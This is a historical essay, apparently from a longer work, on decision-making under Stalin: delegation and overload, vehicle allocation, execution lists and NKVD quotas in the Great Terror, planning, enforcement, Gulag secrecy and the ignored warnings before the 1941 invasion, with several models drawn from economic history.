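Stalin also complained about the opposite problem, writing to Molotov that specialists in Gosplan were really allocating the money while the Politburo was turning from a directing body into "a court of appeals". In September 1931 Ordzhonikidze, who then headed industry, repeatedly bypassed the government and asked the Politburo for more imported steel. Stalin warned Kaganovich that this would reduce the Politburo to "rubber stamping" whatever the ministries resolved.

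He later said the same about himself. He complained that his colleagues settled their disagreements before they came to him, because they knew he couldn't know everything and wanted to make him a rubber stamp. He made an exception for Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of Gosplan, who disagreed with him openly. Gregory quotes Stalin as saying, "I prefer the objections of Voznesensky to their agreements." Mao made a similar complaint about his planners in the 1950s.

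An official who fears blame has reason both to refer too much to Stalin and to settle too much behind his back. He first agrees the answer with every colleague who might object, so that none of them can contradict him in front of Stalin, and then sends the question up, so that the decision is Stalin's. Stalin then has to decide without the arguments he needs to decide well. This is worse than simple overload, because a longer working day wouldn't have given him arguments that were missing from the papers.

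Stalin could evidently change his mind when someone openly objected, at least about money. In December 1947 he told a Politburo meeting that the investment plan was "very swollen" and should be cut from 60 billion roubles to 40 billion. Voznesensky persuaded him to accept 50 billion, and the figure Stalin finally signed was 55 billion, which left only a quarter of the cut he had demanded.

Few other officials can have wanted to copy Voznesensky, and agreeing with colleagues in advance was much safer. Gregory and Harrison point out that Gosplan's honest reporting did not necessarily make him, as its head, popular with the ministers whose results he reported. His Politburo colleagues conspired against him and made Stalin distrust him, and Stalin had him shot in 1950. His objections probably weren't the direct cause, since Stalin had praised him for them. But they had made him enemies, and only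 Stalin's trust had protected him.

### Overload imposed or chosen

The reasoning behind the dictator's curse is persuasive, but the evidence for it is weaker. Gregory and Harrison describe outbursts like that of September 1933 as rare. Their other measure of Stalin's burden, 1,700 hours of meetings in 1934, is inflated.

Stalin's holidays, each counted from his first letter to his last, add up to about 420 days, so the 654 matters in the correspondence come to roughly one and a half a day. The Politburo was settling about ten items a day in those years. Even in 1932, the year of the greatest crisis, the rate in the letters was only about two and a half a day. Stalin may have dealt with other questions by telephone or approved them by saying nothing, and the count leaves out whatever he received and ignored. Still, his deputies seem to have settled most business without anything in writing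 from him.

Rees found that Molotov and Kaganovich consulted Stalin on matters "great and small" but also shielded him from petty issues. In the great majority of the cases they referred to him, Stalin confirmed their proposal or left the decision to them. This fits the idea that they wanted protection from blame more than guidance. A typical referral may therefore have taken him very little time.

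Stalin delegated some decisions for years. From 1930 to 1940 he attended only one meeting of the Orgburo and Secretariat, in 1935, although their control of appointments gave him much of his power. The Secretariat rarely referred its decisions to the Politburo. The Politburo did confirm 300 to 400 Orgburo decisions a year in the mid-1930s, but Stalin showed no sign of wanting to attend the discussions. He could leave a body alone if he trusted the man in charge and decided the most important appointments himself.

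Even officials who did not fear blame had reason to write to the top, because an appeal could win them resources. In 1935 the Gorky region asked for a lower timber target, and a special commission refused but gave it fifty more tractors. Gregory found that the centre typically kept the target and provided the means to meet it. Ordzhonikidze's requests for steel in 1931 look like lobbying of this kind. Sending Stalin the education drafts of 1933 looks more like an attempt to avoid blame, since it is hard to see what else his colleagues stood to gain.

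Stalin's own rules also created some of the requests he received. Nobody could revise a region's grain target without his express approval, so every local leader facing a bad harvest had to get a request to him. He also took on work that his subordinates probably didn't force on him. In August 1932 he told Kaganovich that the main fault in the management of agriculture was organisational, and that summer he spent much of a long letter on how to divide the agriculture commissariat in two.

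Davies, Ilič and Khlevniuk think Stalin's attention to minor matters was part of how he controlled people. Officials could not know which question he would take up next, so they had to treat every question as one he might check. A tax office that audits a few returns at random works in much the same way. Random checks can keep many people careful with little effort from the person checking. But they also give people another reason to ask first, which adds to the work the checks were meant to reduce.

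Gregory and Harrison trace the choice back to Stalin's refusal to be bound by fixed rules, which would have limited his power to move money and machinery wherever he wanted at short notice. Without rules, every dispute needed a ruling from someone. He could have hired more people to give those rulings, but in January 1930 the Central Committee's entire staff was 375, while each major industrial ministry had more than 10,000 employees. Gregory suggests that the leaders may not have wanted a large staff that could temper their power. In *The Political Economy of Stalinism*, he concludes that the failure was due to the economic system (the "horse") and not Stalin (the "jockey"). The two are difficult to separate as causes of overload, because Stalin hated the paperwork but wanted the power that produced it, and he never gave up enough of that power to free himself from the paperwork.

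Historians read this evidence differently depending on how powerful they think Stalin was. Khlevniuk, whom Gregory and Harrison quote, holds that Stalin "initiated all state actions of any significance". The Stakhanov campaign, which Khlevniuk himself helped to document, seems to be an exception. His view fits repression, grain and foreign policy better, since Stalin's letters on those subjects are full of his own proposals.

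Even after the archives opened, J. Arch Getty was among those who doubted that Stalin was the unqualified master of the Politburo. His *Stalin as Prime Minister* (2009) describes an extreme centralisation of decisions, ultimately in Stalin's hands, but puts more weight on informal groups of leaders, some of them outside the Politburo, who met when needed and issued their decisions as Politburo resolutions. The two accounts differ mainly over how often other people decided things while Stalin was attending to something else, and less over whether he could have his way. The rate of one and a half matters a day supports Getty on how often others decided.

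The Soviet system survived Stalin's death in 1953, although an older school, as Khlevniuk describes it, had assumed that it would collapse without him. His colleagues partly restored collective rule, which Gregory and Harrison regard as an unsolved puzzle. The holiday letters suggest part of an answer. Some of these men had been running the state's daily business for twenty years but had lacked any assurance that their decisions would stand.

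## Decisions in bulk: vehicles, death sentences and war supply

Soviet leaders received some requests and proposals by the hundreds or thousands, such as requests for trucks or proposals to shoot people. They could decide each case after a quick look, approve a list drawn up by others, or set a total and let local officials choose the cases. Each method saved them time but reduced their control in a different way.

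### Requests for cars and trucks

In the 1930s anyone in the Soviet Union could write to the government, or to Molotov personally, and ask for a car or a truck. Most vehicles went to about two dozen ministries and regions under quarterly plans, though decrees overturned these plans, as Lazarev and Gregory found in *The wheels of a command economy* (2002). A commission of Molotov and his two deputies in the cabinet handed out the rest request by request, taking them from a reserve fund or from other users' quotas. Stalin did not sit on the commission, so its files are evidence of how Molotov, his closest deputy, coped with such work.

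Lazarev and Gregory (2003), in *Commissars and cars*, studied 557 requests for vehicles from 1933, 92 per cent of the surviving civilian ones. About 70 per cent of the applicants got nothing, 16 per cent got part of what they asked for and 14 per cent got all of it. A delegation of Young Communists from Poltava spent two weeks in Moscow looking for support, met one of Molotov's deputies and went home with a promise that was not kept. The government of the Chuvash republic asked for ten trucks and received twenty cars.

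The commission's staff consisted of a transport adviser named Gorbachev and two secretaries. Gorbachev usually underlined the applicant's name, the number of vehicles and sometimes their purpose, and sorted the requests into categories. Many applicants had sent detailed calculations of what their factory or farm would lose without a truck, but most of this detail never reached the commission. Molotov reviewed only about fifty requests himself. He read those more carefully, but even he couldn't keep track of how the commission was distributing this one commodity.

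Lazarev and Gregory wanted to know what the leaders hoped to gain from the vehicles. One possibility was output, in which case a truck should have gone wherever it would produce most. The other was loyalty, in which case the vehicle was a gift to someone whose support mattered. Suppose applicant $i$ asks for $R_i$ vehicles and gets $V_i$, and the leaders gain $W_i(V_i/R_i)^\theta$ from this. $W_i$ is the weight they give the applicant, and $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, so each extra vehicle brings them less than the one before. They do best when one more vehicle would bring the same gain wherever they sent it, which gives

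$$\log V_i = \text{constant} + \frac{1}{1-\theta}\log W_i - \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\log R_i$$

Both theories lead to this equation and differ only in what determines the weight. For each request, Lazarev and Gregory therefore recorded the applicant's branch, rank and location, the arguments used and the people who supported it. They then estimated which of these were associated with larger allocations.

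| Feature of the request | Expected effect if leaders wanted output | Expected effect if leaders wanted loyalty | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from a top leader | Positive | Strongly positive | Strongly positive |
| Celebrity applicant | None | Strongly positive | Strongly positive |
| Signed in the applicant's own name | Negative | Positive | Strongly positive |
| Economic argument | Positive | None | Weakly negative |
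| Support from planners | Strongly positive | None | None clear |
| Statement that the applicant could pay | Positive | None | Negative |
| Pledge of loyalty | None | Perhaps positive | Negative |

Party bodies asked for 3 per cent of the vehicles in these requests but received 12.5 per cent of those handed out. Transport and communications asked for 14.5 per cent and received 6 per cent. Lazarev and Gregory conclude that the leaders gave out vehicles to win loyalty. They think economic arguments did badly because such arguments relied on rules, and a leader who follows a rule isn't doing anyone a favour.

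The party's success is good evidence for this. The failure of the economic arguments is weaker evidence, because calculations that Gorbachev didn't pass on could hardly have influenced the commission. He underlined names, so even men who cared only about output would have chosen largely by name. The applicants' features also predicted the results poorly. The three statistical models were right in 68 to 73 per cent of cases, while guessing "refused" every time would have been right in 68 per cent. Lazarev and Gregory compare the process to a lottery with a pre-selection of participants, and suggest that the uncertainty served the leaders by keeping applicants hopeful. But three busy men deciding in a hurry could have produced much the same pattern without intending to.

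### Lists of names

In 1937 and 1938 the NKVD, the security police, arrested about 1.5 million people and shot about 700,000, according to *The Great Terror*, a chapter of Jansen and Petrov's biography of Yezhov (2002). Stalin approved a small share of these deaths from lists that the NKVD regularly sent him from February 1937. The lists named people whom the Military Collegium of the Supreme Court was going to try, with their sentences already filled in.

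Rachinsky (2019), in *"The Lists" of Extrajudicial Convictions in the Period 1937-1938*, counts 383 surviving lists from 1936–1938. Stalin signed 357 of them and Molotov 372, while Kaganovich and Voroshilov each signed just under half. The lists from 1937 and 1938 contain 43,634 names.

Stalin learned very little from a list about the people on it. The opening pages gave the regions and the number of people in each category (shooting, ten years in a camp or, rarely, eight years in prison). The pages that followed gave only names for Soviet citizens, without charges or evidence. A commission in Moscow had decided who went on the list. It was supposed to have both the case files and short summaries, but Rachinsky thinks its members hardly ever looked through the files.

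On 12 September 1938 Stalin and a few colleagues approved 3,167 death sentences. If he had spent one minute on each name, he would have needed almost 53 hours. He can't have considered more than a few, probably people he knew or had heard of. Rachinsky's 2024 lecture, *Stalin's shooting lists in the soviet state terror system*, gives examples. Stalin wrote "Wait for now" beside the name of his old friend Abel Enukidze, and changed the sentence of the Polish communist Vera Kostrzewa from death to ten years. It is unclear how often he intervened like this. In 2019 Rachinsky described the lists as "littered" with changes to sentences, but in the lecture he said the markings were not too numerous.

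The trial that followed usually lasted between five and twenty minutes, and the judges almost always imposed the sentence on the list. In August 1938 they sentenced people from Stalingrad before Stalin had approved the list, but the executioners waited until he, Molotov and Andrei Zhdanov signed it on 12 September. They shot the prisoners four days later. About 540 people, mostly former NKVD officers, were on separate lists, and the NKVD shot them without trial once Stalin had signed.

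Yezhov also sent Stalin about 15,000 police reports between January 1937 and August 1938, or some 25 a day, according to Khlevniuk, in addition to spending hundreds of hours in Stalin's office. Stalin read at least some of the reports with interest. On a September 1937 report about the arrest of supposed Polish spies, he wrote "Very good!" and told Yezhov to keep digging. But the reports came from the organisation whose work Stalin needed to judge, and its investigators were beating prisoners to get the confessions described in them.

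### Quotas

About ten times as many people died under an order that didn't require Stalin to see any names. On 3 July 1937 he telegraphed regional party secretaries about "returning kulaks and criminals", giving them five days to report how many people each region proposed to shoot and how many to deport (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin 2006, *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*). Kulaks were the better-off peasants whom the state had dispossessed and deported a few years earlier. Khrushchev, who then ran the Moscow party, reported 41,305 people, 8,500 of them for shooting.

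Stalin met Yezhov fifteen times between 4 and 29 July. On 30 July Yezhov presented Order No. 00447, which set limits on how many people 64 republics and provinces and the labour camps could shoot (75,950 in total) and imprison (193,000). In each region a *troika*, normally the NKVD chief, the party secretary and the procurator, would pass the sentences. Nobody knows for certain whether Yezhov or the regions first proposed the limits.

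Moscow set the total number of shootings, but local NKVD officers chose the victims. Yezhov's *Operational Order* (1937) describes its targets so broadly, including former kulaks, escaped prisoners, church activists and former members of other parties, that an officer could find candidates almost anywhere. The NKVD chief in Western Siberia, whose limit for shootings was then 10,800, told his men that they could arrest 20,000 people if they needed to and choose among them later. An officer in Tiumen later testified that he had put 50 to 60 cases an hour to the troika, which didn't examine the alleged crimes.

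Regional NKVD chiefs also had a reason to ask for higher limits. Gregory and colleagues compare the terror to Soviet production planning, because the leaders judged NKVD officers on fulfilling their limits, as they judged factory managers on output. Yezhov encouraged regional chiefs to ask for more, and a cautious officer could expect suspicion or worse. In Omsk, Stalin approved an increase in the limit for shootings from the original 1,000 to 8,000. Jansen and Petrov report that on 10 December 1937 the Omsk chief told Yezhov that his troika had sentenced 11,050 people to death, and asked him to approve the 50 above his latest limit. Moscow evidently expected an exact total, although it had let Omsk choose all 11,050 people.

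Stalin could raise a limit with very little effort. He and Molotov allowed Krasnoyarsk to shoot another 6,600 people in a note that Stalin appears to have written in pencil on a small slip of paper. The Bukovsky Archive's *1937 to 1952*, a catalogue of Soviet documents, dates the slip to 31 December 1938, which is almost certainly too late, because the mass operations had ended in November. *Особая тройка НКВД Красноярского края* (Potapova and Babii, 2021), a study of the Krasnoyarsk troika, reports that on 22 December Beria, who had replaced Yezhov, cancelled any death sentence by a troika or similar body that officers had not carried out by 17 November. The permit more likely dates from between August 1937 and the autumn of 1938.

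The Politburo also raised limits for many regions at once, adding 57,200 people on 31 January 1938, 48,000 of them to be shot. It extended the troikas' work in the listed regions and ordered those elsewhere to finish by 15 February (Bukovsky Archive, *31 January 1938, Pb 57-48*, 2017). By November 1938 the troikas had condemned 767,397 people under Order No. 00447, including 386,798 to death, five times the original limit.

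It is less certain that Stalin personally approved every increase. Jansen and Petrov estimate that Yezhov approved about 300,000 of the additional places without a formal Politburo decision. They think he was following Stalin's instructions, some of them oral, which is plausible given how often the two men met. But they note that Stalin's papers in the Presidential Archive were still inaccessible when they wrote. They conclude that most regions kept strictly to their limits, though some executed more people than they were allowed to.

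Quotas did not make the growth of the totals unavoidable. In the 1930 campaign against the kulaks, the leaders set a limit of 60,000 people for camps or execution and rejected requests from the Urals and other regions for higher limits. The police had reached about 65,000 by May. When local officers pushed the numbers up again in 1937, Stalin wanted them to.

The NKVD had less success when it tried to review individual cases in Moscow. Its separate operations against Poles, Germans and other national minorities had no quotas. Regional officers sent short accounts of each prisoner to Moscow in bound albums, where the chief procurator and either Yezhov or his deputy were to confirm the sentences. Heads of NKVD departments went through the albums first, often covering between 600 and 2,000 cases in one evening. Reviewing 2,000 cases in five hours would leave nine seconds for each prisoner. Even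 so, decisions fell months behind, and in September 1938 the Politburo handed the cases to regional troikas.

According to Gregory and Harrison, Stalin then ended the mass operations in November with a single memorandum. The NKVD had prepared lists of another 1,800 people but had not yet sent them to him. These people's cases went to other bodies, which released some of them. Stalin could start, enlarge and stop the killing without knowing who most of the victims were.

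### How much one signature covered

Molotov's commission considered, or at least glanced at, each request for a vehicle. But an execution list had about 114 names on average, and the Krasnoyarsk permit covered 6,600 people. Decisions about whole groups could cover even more. In 1940 the Politburo approved Beria's proposal to shoot captured Poles, with two members voting by telephone. The NKVD killed about 22,000 people under that decision, as Gregory (2008) recounts in *Lenin's Brain and Other Tales from the Secret Soviet Archives*.

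The more cases a decision covered, the less Stalin knew about each one. A leader reading a single request could in principle ask whether the applicant needed the truck, and when reading a list of names he could at least spare or condemn someone he recognised. Rachinsky points out that with the troikas the leaders checked only the number of people convicted, and that in the national operations they decided only in general terms whom to target.

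A quota therefore suits a ruler who cares about the total and doesn't much mind which cases make it up. Stalin seems to have seen the terror this way. Yezhov told his regional chiefs that it was "not such a big deal" if they shot an extra thousand people, and Jansen and Petrov suspect he was repeating Stalin. Quotas work badly when mistakes matter to the ruler. In a war, he will soon find out if a factory has met its aircraft quota with planes that don't fly.

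### War supply and the generals

On 30 June 1941, eight days after Germany invaded, Soviet leaders set up the State Defence Committee under Stalin. It issued 9,971 decrees and orders before it closed in September 1945, or about 6.5 a day. The committee and the Politburo together decided roughly as many matters a year as the Politburo alone had before the war. Stalin signed many of the committee's decrees, though not necessarily after studying them.

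In the first months of the war, Stalin dealt with some supply questions in great detail. General Pavel Belov, who commanded a cavalry corps near Moscow, recalled that Stalin promised him 1,500 submachine guns and two batteries of new field guns in November 1941. In December Stalin telegraphed the directors of two aircraft factories that the army needed the Il-2 ground-attack plane like air and bread. He complained that one of them was producing a single Il-2 a day, and said this was his last warning. Such a threat could get results from one factory, but Stalin could not send one to every factory that was behind, and a factory that got extra metal or engines after a threat might be taking them from another.

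In February 1942 the committee divided war production among its members. Molotov took tanks, Malenkov and Beria aircraft, Voznesensky ammunition, and Anastas Mikoyan the army's food, fuel and clothing. In December it set up an operations bureau, in which Molotov, Beria, Malenkov and Mikoyan supervised the main war industries and the railways from day to day. This fits Stalin's office log, in which ministers made up a smaller share of visitors during the war.

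This differed from a quota because Stalin gave each deputy a field and some authority to settle problems in it. He could also judge the results fairly easily, because commanders at the front knew whether shells had arrived and had no reason to protect the official who should have sent them. He rarely had such a check in peacetime, when the ministry that made a product usually also reported on it.

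Stalin was slower to trust his generals. In September 1941 he refused to let the armies around Kiev withdraw until it was too late, and the Germans captured several hundred thousand men. In May 1942 he let an offensive near Kharkov continue after the General Staff warned of the danger, and lost another large force. Most military historians think he changed after that. He made Georgii Zhukov deputy supreme commander in August 1942, and gave Zhukov and Aleksandr Vasilevsky, the chief of the General Staff, about two months to prepare the counter-offensive at Stalingrad.

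How much Stalin changed is harder to judge, because much of the evidence comes from the memoirs of generals who wanted credit for the victories. He certainly listened more and increasingly left the details of operations to professionals. But he kept the final decision on major offensives and expected daily reports from the officers he sent to the front. At 3:30 a.m. on 17 August 1943, Vasilevsky's report for the previous day had still not arrived. Stalin wrote to him that he would lose his post as chief of the General Staff if he forgot his duty again.

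## What the Soviet centre left undecided or could not enforce

Stalin was waiting for Vasilevsky's report, so he noticed within hours that it was late. Nobody in Moscow could follow the whole economy that closely. The leaders watched a few figures, and on much else they either made no decision or made decisions that were not carried out.

### Plans without a final version

In the 1930s the Politburo consistently set three economic targets: the investment budget, grain collections and foreign exchange. Gregory and Harrison found this in the letters Stalin's deputies sent him. According to Gregory, the Politburo also set a few output targets for important goods, which Stalin sometimes corrected by hand. In 1951 Malenkov proposed that industrial output grow by 80 per cent under the new five-year plan, and Stalin wrote 70 in the margin. He also raised the growth target for grain from 35–40 to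 40–50 per cent.

Gosplan could fill in only some of the rest. It drew up balances that matched the supply of a good with its uses. In the early 1930s the fullest of these covered thirty raw materials, eight sources of energy and four types of machinery. Soon after the war Gosplan could set targets for 127 products. The ministries and their factories had to decide nearly everything else.

Even the investment budget gave the Politburo less control than it seemed to. The Politburo set it in roubles, and the ministries avoided telling the centre what their projects would cost. If building costs rose by a quarter, the same budget paid for a fifth less construction. Gregory and Harrison found no sign that anyone knew how much real investment the money had bought.

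The plans were rarely finished. Ministries and factories worked from versions marked "draft" or "preliminary", which almost any superior could change. In the ministries' archives, researchers have found only one finalized annual plan, for light industry in 1939. Some final plans may have been lost, but the people carrying them out also described unfinished plans. At a meeting in December 1946, the minister of the aviation industry complained, "It is better to have one plan than to change it twenty times." Some large enterprises near Moscow told Gosplan's representatives that they had not seen an annual plan for years.

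The leadership itself caused much of the confusion. After the Politburo's transport committee had approved the distribution of vehicles for the first quarter of 1933, the Politburo tripled the Kazakh party committee's allocation of trucks and assigned 90 per cent of cars to the bodies that controlled farming. A binding plan would have restricted Stalin as well as the ministries. He regarded such changes as part of planning, and wrote that only bureaucrats could think the work ended once a plan existed.

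Constant revision of the plans gave ministries a reason to hide how much they could produce. Suppose a ministry can produce 100 engines. If it admits this and another ministry falls behind, Moscow may order it to make 110. If it admits to only 90, it has ten in reserve. Ministries proposed modest targets to Gosplan while quietly setting tougher ones for their own factories. They also submitted their proposals at the last minute and withheld figures on grounds of national security. In April 1933 Gosplan complained that the ministries' plans were too incomplete to use.

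Gosplan therefore had to bargain without knowing what was possible. In October 1935 the heavy industry ministry proposed to raise output by 19.7 per cent, and Gosplan asked for 28–30 per cent. The ministry agreed to 26 per cent but demanded another 1.5 billion roubles of investment, and the Politburo granted half of that. Gosplan could not tell from the bargaining whether 26 per cent was a fair estimate of what the factories could do.

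Stalin still got the broad result he wanted. Gregory and Harrison cite an estimate that real output doubled between 1928 and 1937 while investment quadrupled, because the state held down consumption so severely. The centre could push the economy towards investment with a few crude instruments, but it had much less control over what the money built and what each project cost.

### An order to stop

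In 1929 Stalin started a campaign against "wreckers", the managers and engineers whom the party accused of sabotage. Local party officials and police carried out most of it. Managers in the Donbass, a coal-mining region, reported that more than half of their specialists were in prison, and by 1930 the damage to production was obvious. On 20 January 1931 the Politburo adopted Stalin's instruction to local party organisations not to let anyone remove directors of major works without Moscow's permission.

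Local officials kept interfering in factories despite the centre's order. In February a factory director in Rostov wrote to Ordzhonikidze that the regional party had put its own managers into his factory and handed managers and specialists over to the police and the courts. The Rostov organisation was censured in March. In May and June the Politburo had to promise another director normal working conditions and an end to police interrogations of specialists in the region. The Central Committee then called a special meeting on the harassment, and a new law required a ministry's agreement before anyone could arrest a director. In August the Central Committee dismissed a local party leader who had replaced factory managers with party officials. It was still issuing rebukes in April 1933, more than two years after the order.

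Stalin had worried about this kind of failure before. In August 1929 he wrote to Molotov that the local police might never learn of a new decision on grain. A year later he proposed a permanent commission to check that officials carried out the centre's decisions, which would otherwise "remain completely on paper". The Politburo's secrecy probably made enforcement harder. Officials who passed on a Central Committee decision were not allowed to reveal where it came from, so people further down might not have known who had issued the order.

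Gregory treats the episode as evidence that the dictator could not control local officials. That is probably right, but some officials may also have doubted that the order would last. Stalin had started the campaign and could start it again, and a party secretary who had protected engineers might then have to explain why. Later in 1933, Stalin took the procurator's side against Ordzhonikidze over the prosecution of officials for incomplete combine harvesters. Officials who had kept looking for culprits in the factories would have felt vindicated.

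The Politburo responded by moving the power to punish from local party bodies to the interior ministry and the procurator's office. This left it with fewer organisations to restrain, but those two later carried out the Great Terror.

### Checking and punishing

When an order failed, Stalin often could not tell whether his subordinates had shirked or the order had been impossible. Markevich, in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, modelled this problem and tested the model on the records of the party control commission, which Stalin had set up in 1934 to check that party and state bodies carried out the party's decisions. The commission could reprimand people, expel them from the party or send their cases to the courts. It could also help them, for example by finding cement or sending an inspector to chase their suppliers.

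In the model, the subordinate knows whether the order is feasible and the dictator doesn't. If the order matters enough, the dictator both punishes and helps, which gets it done whatever the cause of the failure. For a less important order, doing both costs more than success is worth. The dictator can punish without helping, but this works only if the order was feasible in the first place. Let $\alpha$ be the share of orders that are infeasible, $Q$ the value of success and $C$ the cost of punishing. Subordinates then shirk on feasible orders with probability

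$$p = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{C}{Q-C}$$

At this level of shirking, the dictator on average neither gains nor loses by punishing a failure. Suppose he loses a quarter as much by punishing as he gains from a success. Subordinates then shirk on about 8 per cent of feasible orders if one order in five is infeasible, and on 33 per cent if half are. Careless planning therefore makes shirking safer, because a subordinate who hasn't tried looks just like one who was given an impossible task.

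Markevich classified 507 economic cases that the commission's governing bureau decided in six selected years. The table gives the percentage of each year's cases that had each outcome.

| Decision | 1934 | 1937 | 1940 | 1944 | 1948 | 1951 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punished and helped | 34 | 39 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Threatened and helped | 21 | 24 | 71 | 45 | 3 | 7 |
| Helped only | 5 | 7 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
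| Punished only | 33 | 27 | 5 | 5 | 89 | 61 |
| Threatened only | 7 | 2 | 17 | 36 | 8 | 11 |
| *Number of cases* | 164 | 41 | 127 | 84 | 37 | 54 |

The commission gave some help in more than half of cases, so it evidently accepted that many failures were not simply the subordinate's fault. Markevich thinks the Great Terror made threats so believable that by 1940 the commission seldom needed to carry them out. After the war, he suggests, it had to punish people again to restore its reputation.

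The 1948 figures only weakly support the second half of this story, because 24 of that year's 37 cases concerned theft or fraud, compared with 2 of 127 in 1940. Extra supplies such as cement would not resolve a theft case, so a commission that dealt mainly with such cases would punish without helping, whatever its reputation.

The commission was also small. Its central staff fell from 97 people in 1934 to between 15 and 20 during the war, and was only 41 in 1951. From July 1940 to February 1941 its bureau received 789 reports from its representatives in the regions and made decisions on 83 of them. Some of the others probably needed no decision, and smaller groups dealt with some of the rest. But the commission reported in 1952 that it had almost never managed to monitor local party organisations, because it had too few staff.

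In about a quarter of the 507 cases, the commission threatened the culprit's superiors and told them to put things right. This made sense because a ministry knew more about its own factories, but it also returned the problem to people with interests to protect. A powerful superior could ignore the commission. When it passed a case to Ordzhonikidze, it asked him to act without threatening him.

### Labour camps with secret addresses

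In June 1947 a new law made it a crime to disclose a long list of state secrets, even through carelessness. It followed a scandal over two Soviet scientists who had shared early results of their cancer research with Americans. *Secrecy, Fear, and Transaction Costs* (Harrison, 2012) traces the law's effects on the Gulag, which administered the forced labour camps. Within days, the Gulag's leaders had put the location of the camps at the top of their own list of secrets. The government issued 47 pages of detailed instructions in March 1948, but classified them top secret, so officials cleared only for "secret" papers could not read about their new duties.

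The camps had to buy food and fuel, but secrecy rules obstructed their orders and payments. In February 1949 the Gulag in Moscow learned that the fuel distributor in Moldavia was returning the local camps' orders. The orders were secret because they contained the camps' addresses, and the distributor could accept secret orders only from military units. The interior ministry had also told camps to use mailbox numbers in ordinary correspondence, but the state bank had their full names on file and rejected payments that didn't match. A list matching the numbers to the camps would have solved this, but the list would have been secret, and the ministry's rules prohibited anyone from extracting information from secret documents.

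In September 1949 the acting head of the Gulag proposed disguising each camp as either a numbered "troop unit" or a numbered "facility" of the interior ministry. Officials drafted decrees for both options. In January 1950 the ministry's finance officers pointed out that troop units could not have overdrafts, while the camps were using 10.6 billion roubles of bank credit. A bank official added that everyone knew the state bank didn't finance troop units, so that name would reveal that they were camps.

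The ministry's leaders approved the troop units "in principle" in May and asked three departments to review the question again. By August the drafts had gone back to facilities. The ministry enacted neither plan. One timber camp had trouble even replacing its worn-out seals. In November 1949 it asked the ministry's regional office for permission to order new ones, and the office refused. The camp's chief appealed to Moscow in March 1950, and Moscow had still not decided in late April.

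Camp officials kept business going by bending the rules. They reported what they were doing to their superiors, who would then share the blame, and lobbied for a change. Gradually they became less afraid. Harrison's paper records that officials adopted neither of the two plans drafted in 1949. A decree finally settled the matter with new mailbox numbers on 27 February 1953, four years later and six days before Stalin died. In its summary of the paper, the Hoover Institution writes that officials never adopted any of their solutions, which is true only of the 1949 plans.

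In Harrison's account, the question never went higher than the interior minister. Under the dictator's curse, other officials who feared blame sent Stalin trivial questions, which would have overloaded him. Here the same fear kept a practical question circulating among departments for years, and Stalin would not have known about it.

Harrison's wider argument is that secrecy uses up some of what a regime can do. He writes what the dictator has left to use, $r$, as

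$$r(\sigma) = \bar{x} - s(\sigma) - t(\sigma)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is everything the economy could produce and $\sigma$ is the level of secrecy. As secrecy rises, the losses from unauthorised dealing, $s$, fall, but the costs of official business, $t$, increase. The losses fall because people who can't share information find it harder to trade on the side. More secrecy is worthwhile only while it reduces $s$ by more than it raises $t$.

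The camp file is good evidence that $t$ rose, but it doesn't show by how much, or whether Stalin had exceeded the level of secrecy that best served his own purposes. Harrison thinks the breakdown in supply was more threatened than real, because so many people worked around the rules. He also thinks the delay had one advantage, since it gave junior officials time to find an arrangement that worked before the ministry made it law.

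Officials in democracies also put off decisions, but voters, competitors and newspapers can punish them for it. Soviet officials answered only to their superiors. Stalin could frighten them, but fear made them even less willing to put their names to a decision.

### The warnings before June 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 and caught its army badly unprepared, although Stalin had received many warnings. Rees calls this the most dramatic policy failure of the Stalin era. He quotes Khrushchev's explanation that officials sent such information "with fear" and that the leaders, who were conditioned against it, "assessed [it] with reservation".

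Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, coloured his report of 20 March 1941. He listed many signs of a coming attack, including a plan for three German army groups to advance on Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev, but concluded that talk of war that spring was probably disinformation from British or even German intelligence. This was close to what Stalin already believed. Golikov did not hide or invent facts, as Chinese officials later did with harvests, but his conclusion gave a busy reader a reason to ignore the signs he had listed.

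A much plainer report reached Stalin on 17 June, five days before the invasion. Vsevolod Merkulov, the head of state security, passed on word from a source in the German air force's headquarters that preparations were complete and the attack could come at any time. Stalin rejected this accurate warning, writing an obscene comment on the report and calling the source a "disinformer".

Stalin had some grounds for his suspicion. Britain was fighting Germany almost alone and had good reason to want the Soviet Union in the war, the Germans were spreading false explanations for their troop movements, and some predicted dates for the attack had already passed. Still, the evidence suggests that Stalin's judgement was a bigger problem than missing information. The two are hard to separate completely, because officials knew he disbelieved the warnings and so had reason to soften their reports. More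 reports might not have helped, since he could have dismissed those too.

### What waited for Stalin

After the war much of the government's work went on without Stalin. In *Cold Peace*, a study of the ruling circle from 1945 to 1953, Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk argue, according to a review in Reviews in History, that Stalin controlled politics absolutely but left many economic decisions to committees of the Council of Ministers, where younger officials with technical training sat alongside the old leaders. When Stalin was away from Moscow, the Council's inner bureau often debated questions fully and set up commissions to establish the facts.

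The bureau could do this even though Stalin kept changing who led it. Rees records that Beria, Voznesensky and Malenkov began to take turns as chairman in March 1948, and that five men shared the job from September 1949, after Voznesensky's fall. Bulganin became chairman in 1950 because Stalin feared an alliance between Malenkov and Beria, but from February 1951 Bulganin had to take turns with both of them. These changes prevented any one deputy from becoming too strong, but they don't seem to have stopped the routine work, which depended more on regular meetings and staff than on the chairman.

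Stalin could still take back control of a question, as he did with the currency reform of 1947, and his deputies knew which subjects to leave alone. Gorlizki and Khlevniuk found that Beria and Malenkov saw the need for serious reform of both the Gulag and agriculture and were already developing plans. But the two men realised that putting these plans to Stalin would be useless and dangerous. Rees also thinks that problems accumulated in Stalin's last years as his abilities declined and nobody could safely propose anything new.

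This kind of delay does not appear in a count of decisions, because the deputies never raised the question with Stalin. His workload had little to do with it. Malenkov and Beria saw him constantly, and he could have heard their proposals in an evening if they had dared to make them.

The number of prisoners in the Gulag peaked in 1952. Stalin died on 5 March 1953. On 28 March, on Beria's initiative, the Council of Ministers ordered the interior ministry to hand most of its camps to the Ministry of Justice.

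## Mao's telegrams to his field commanders, 1946–1953

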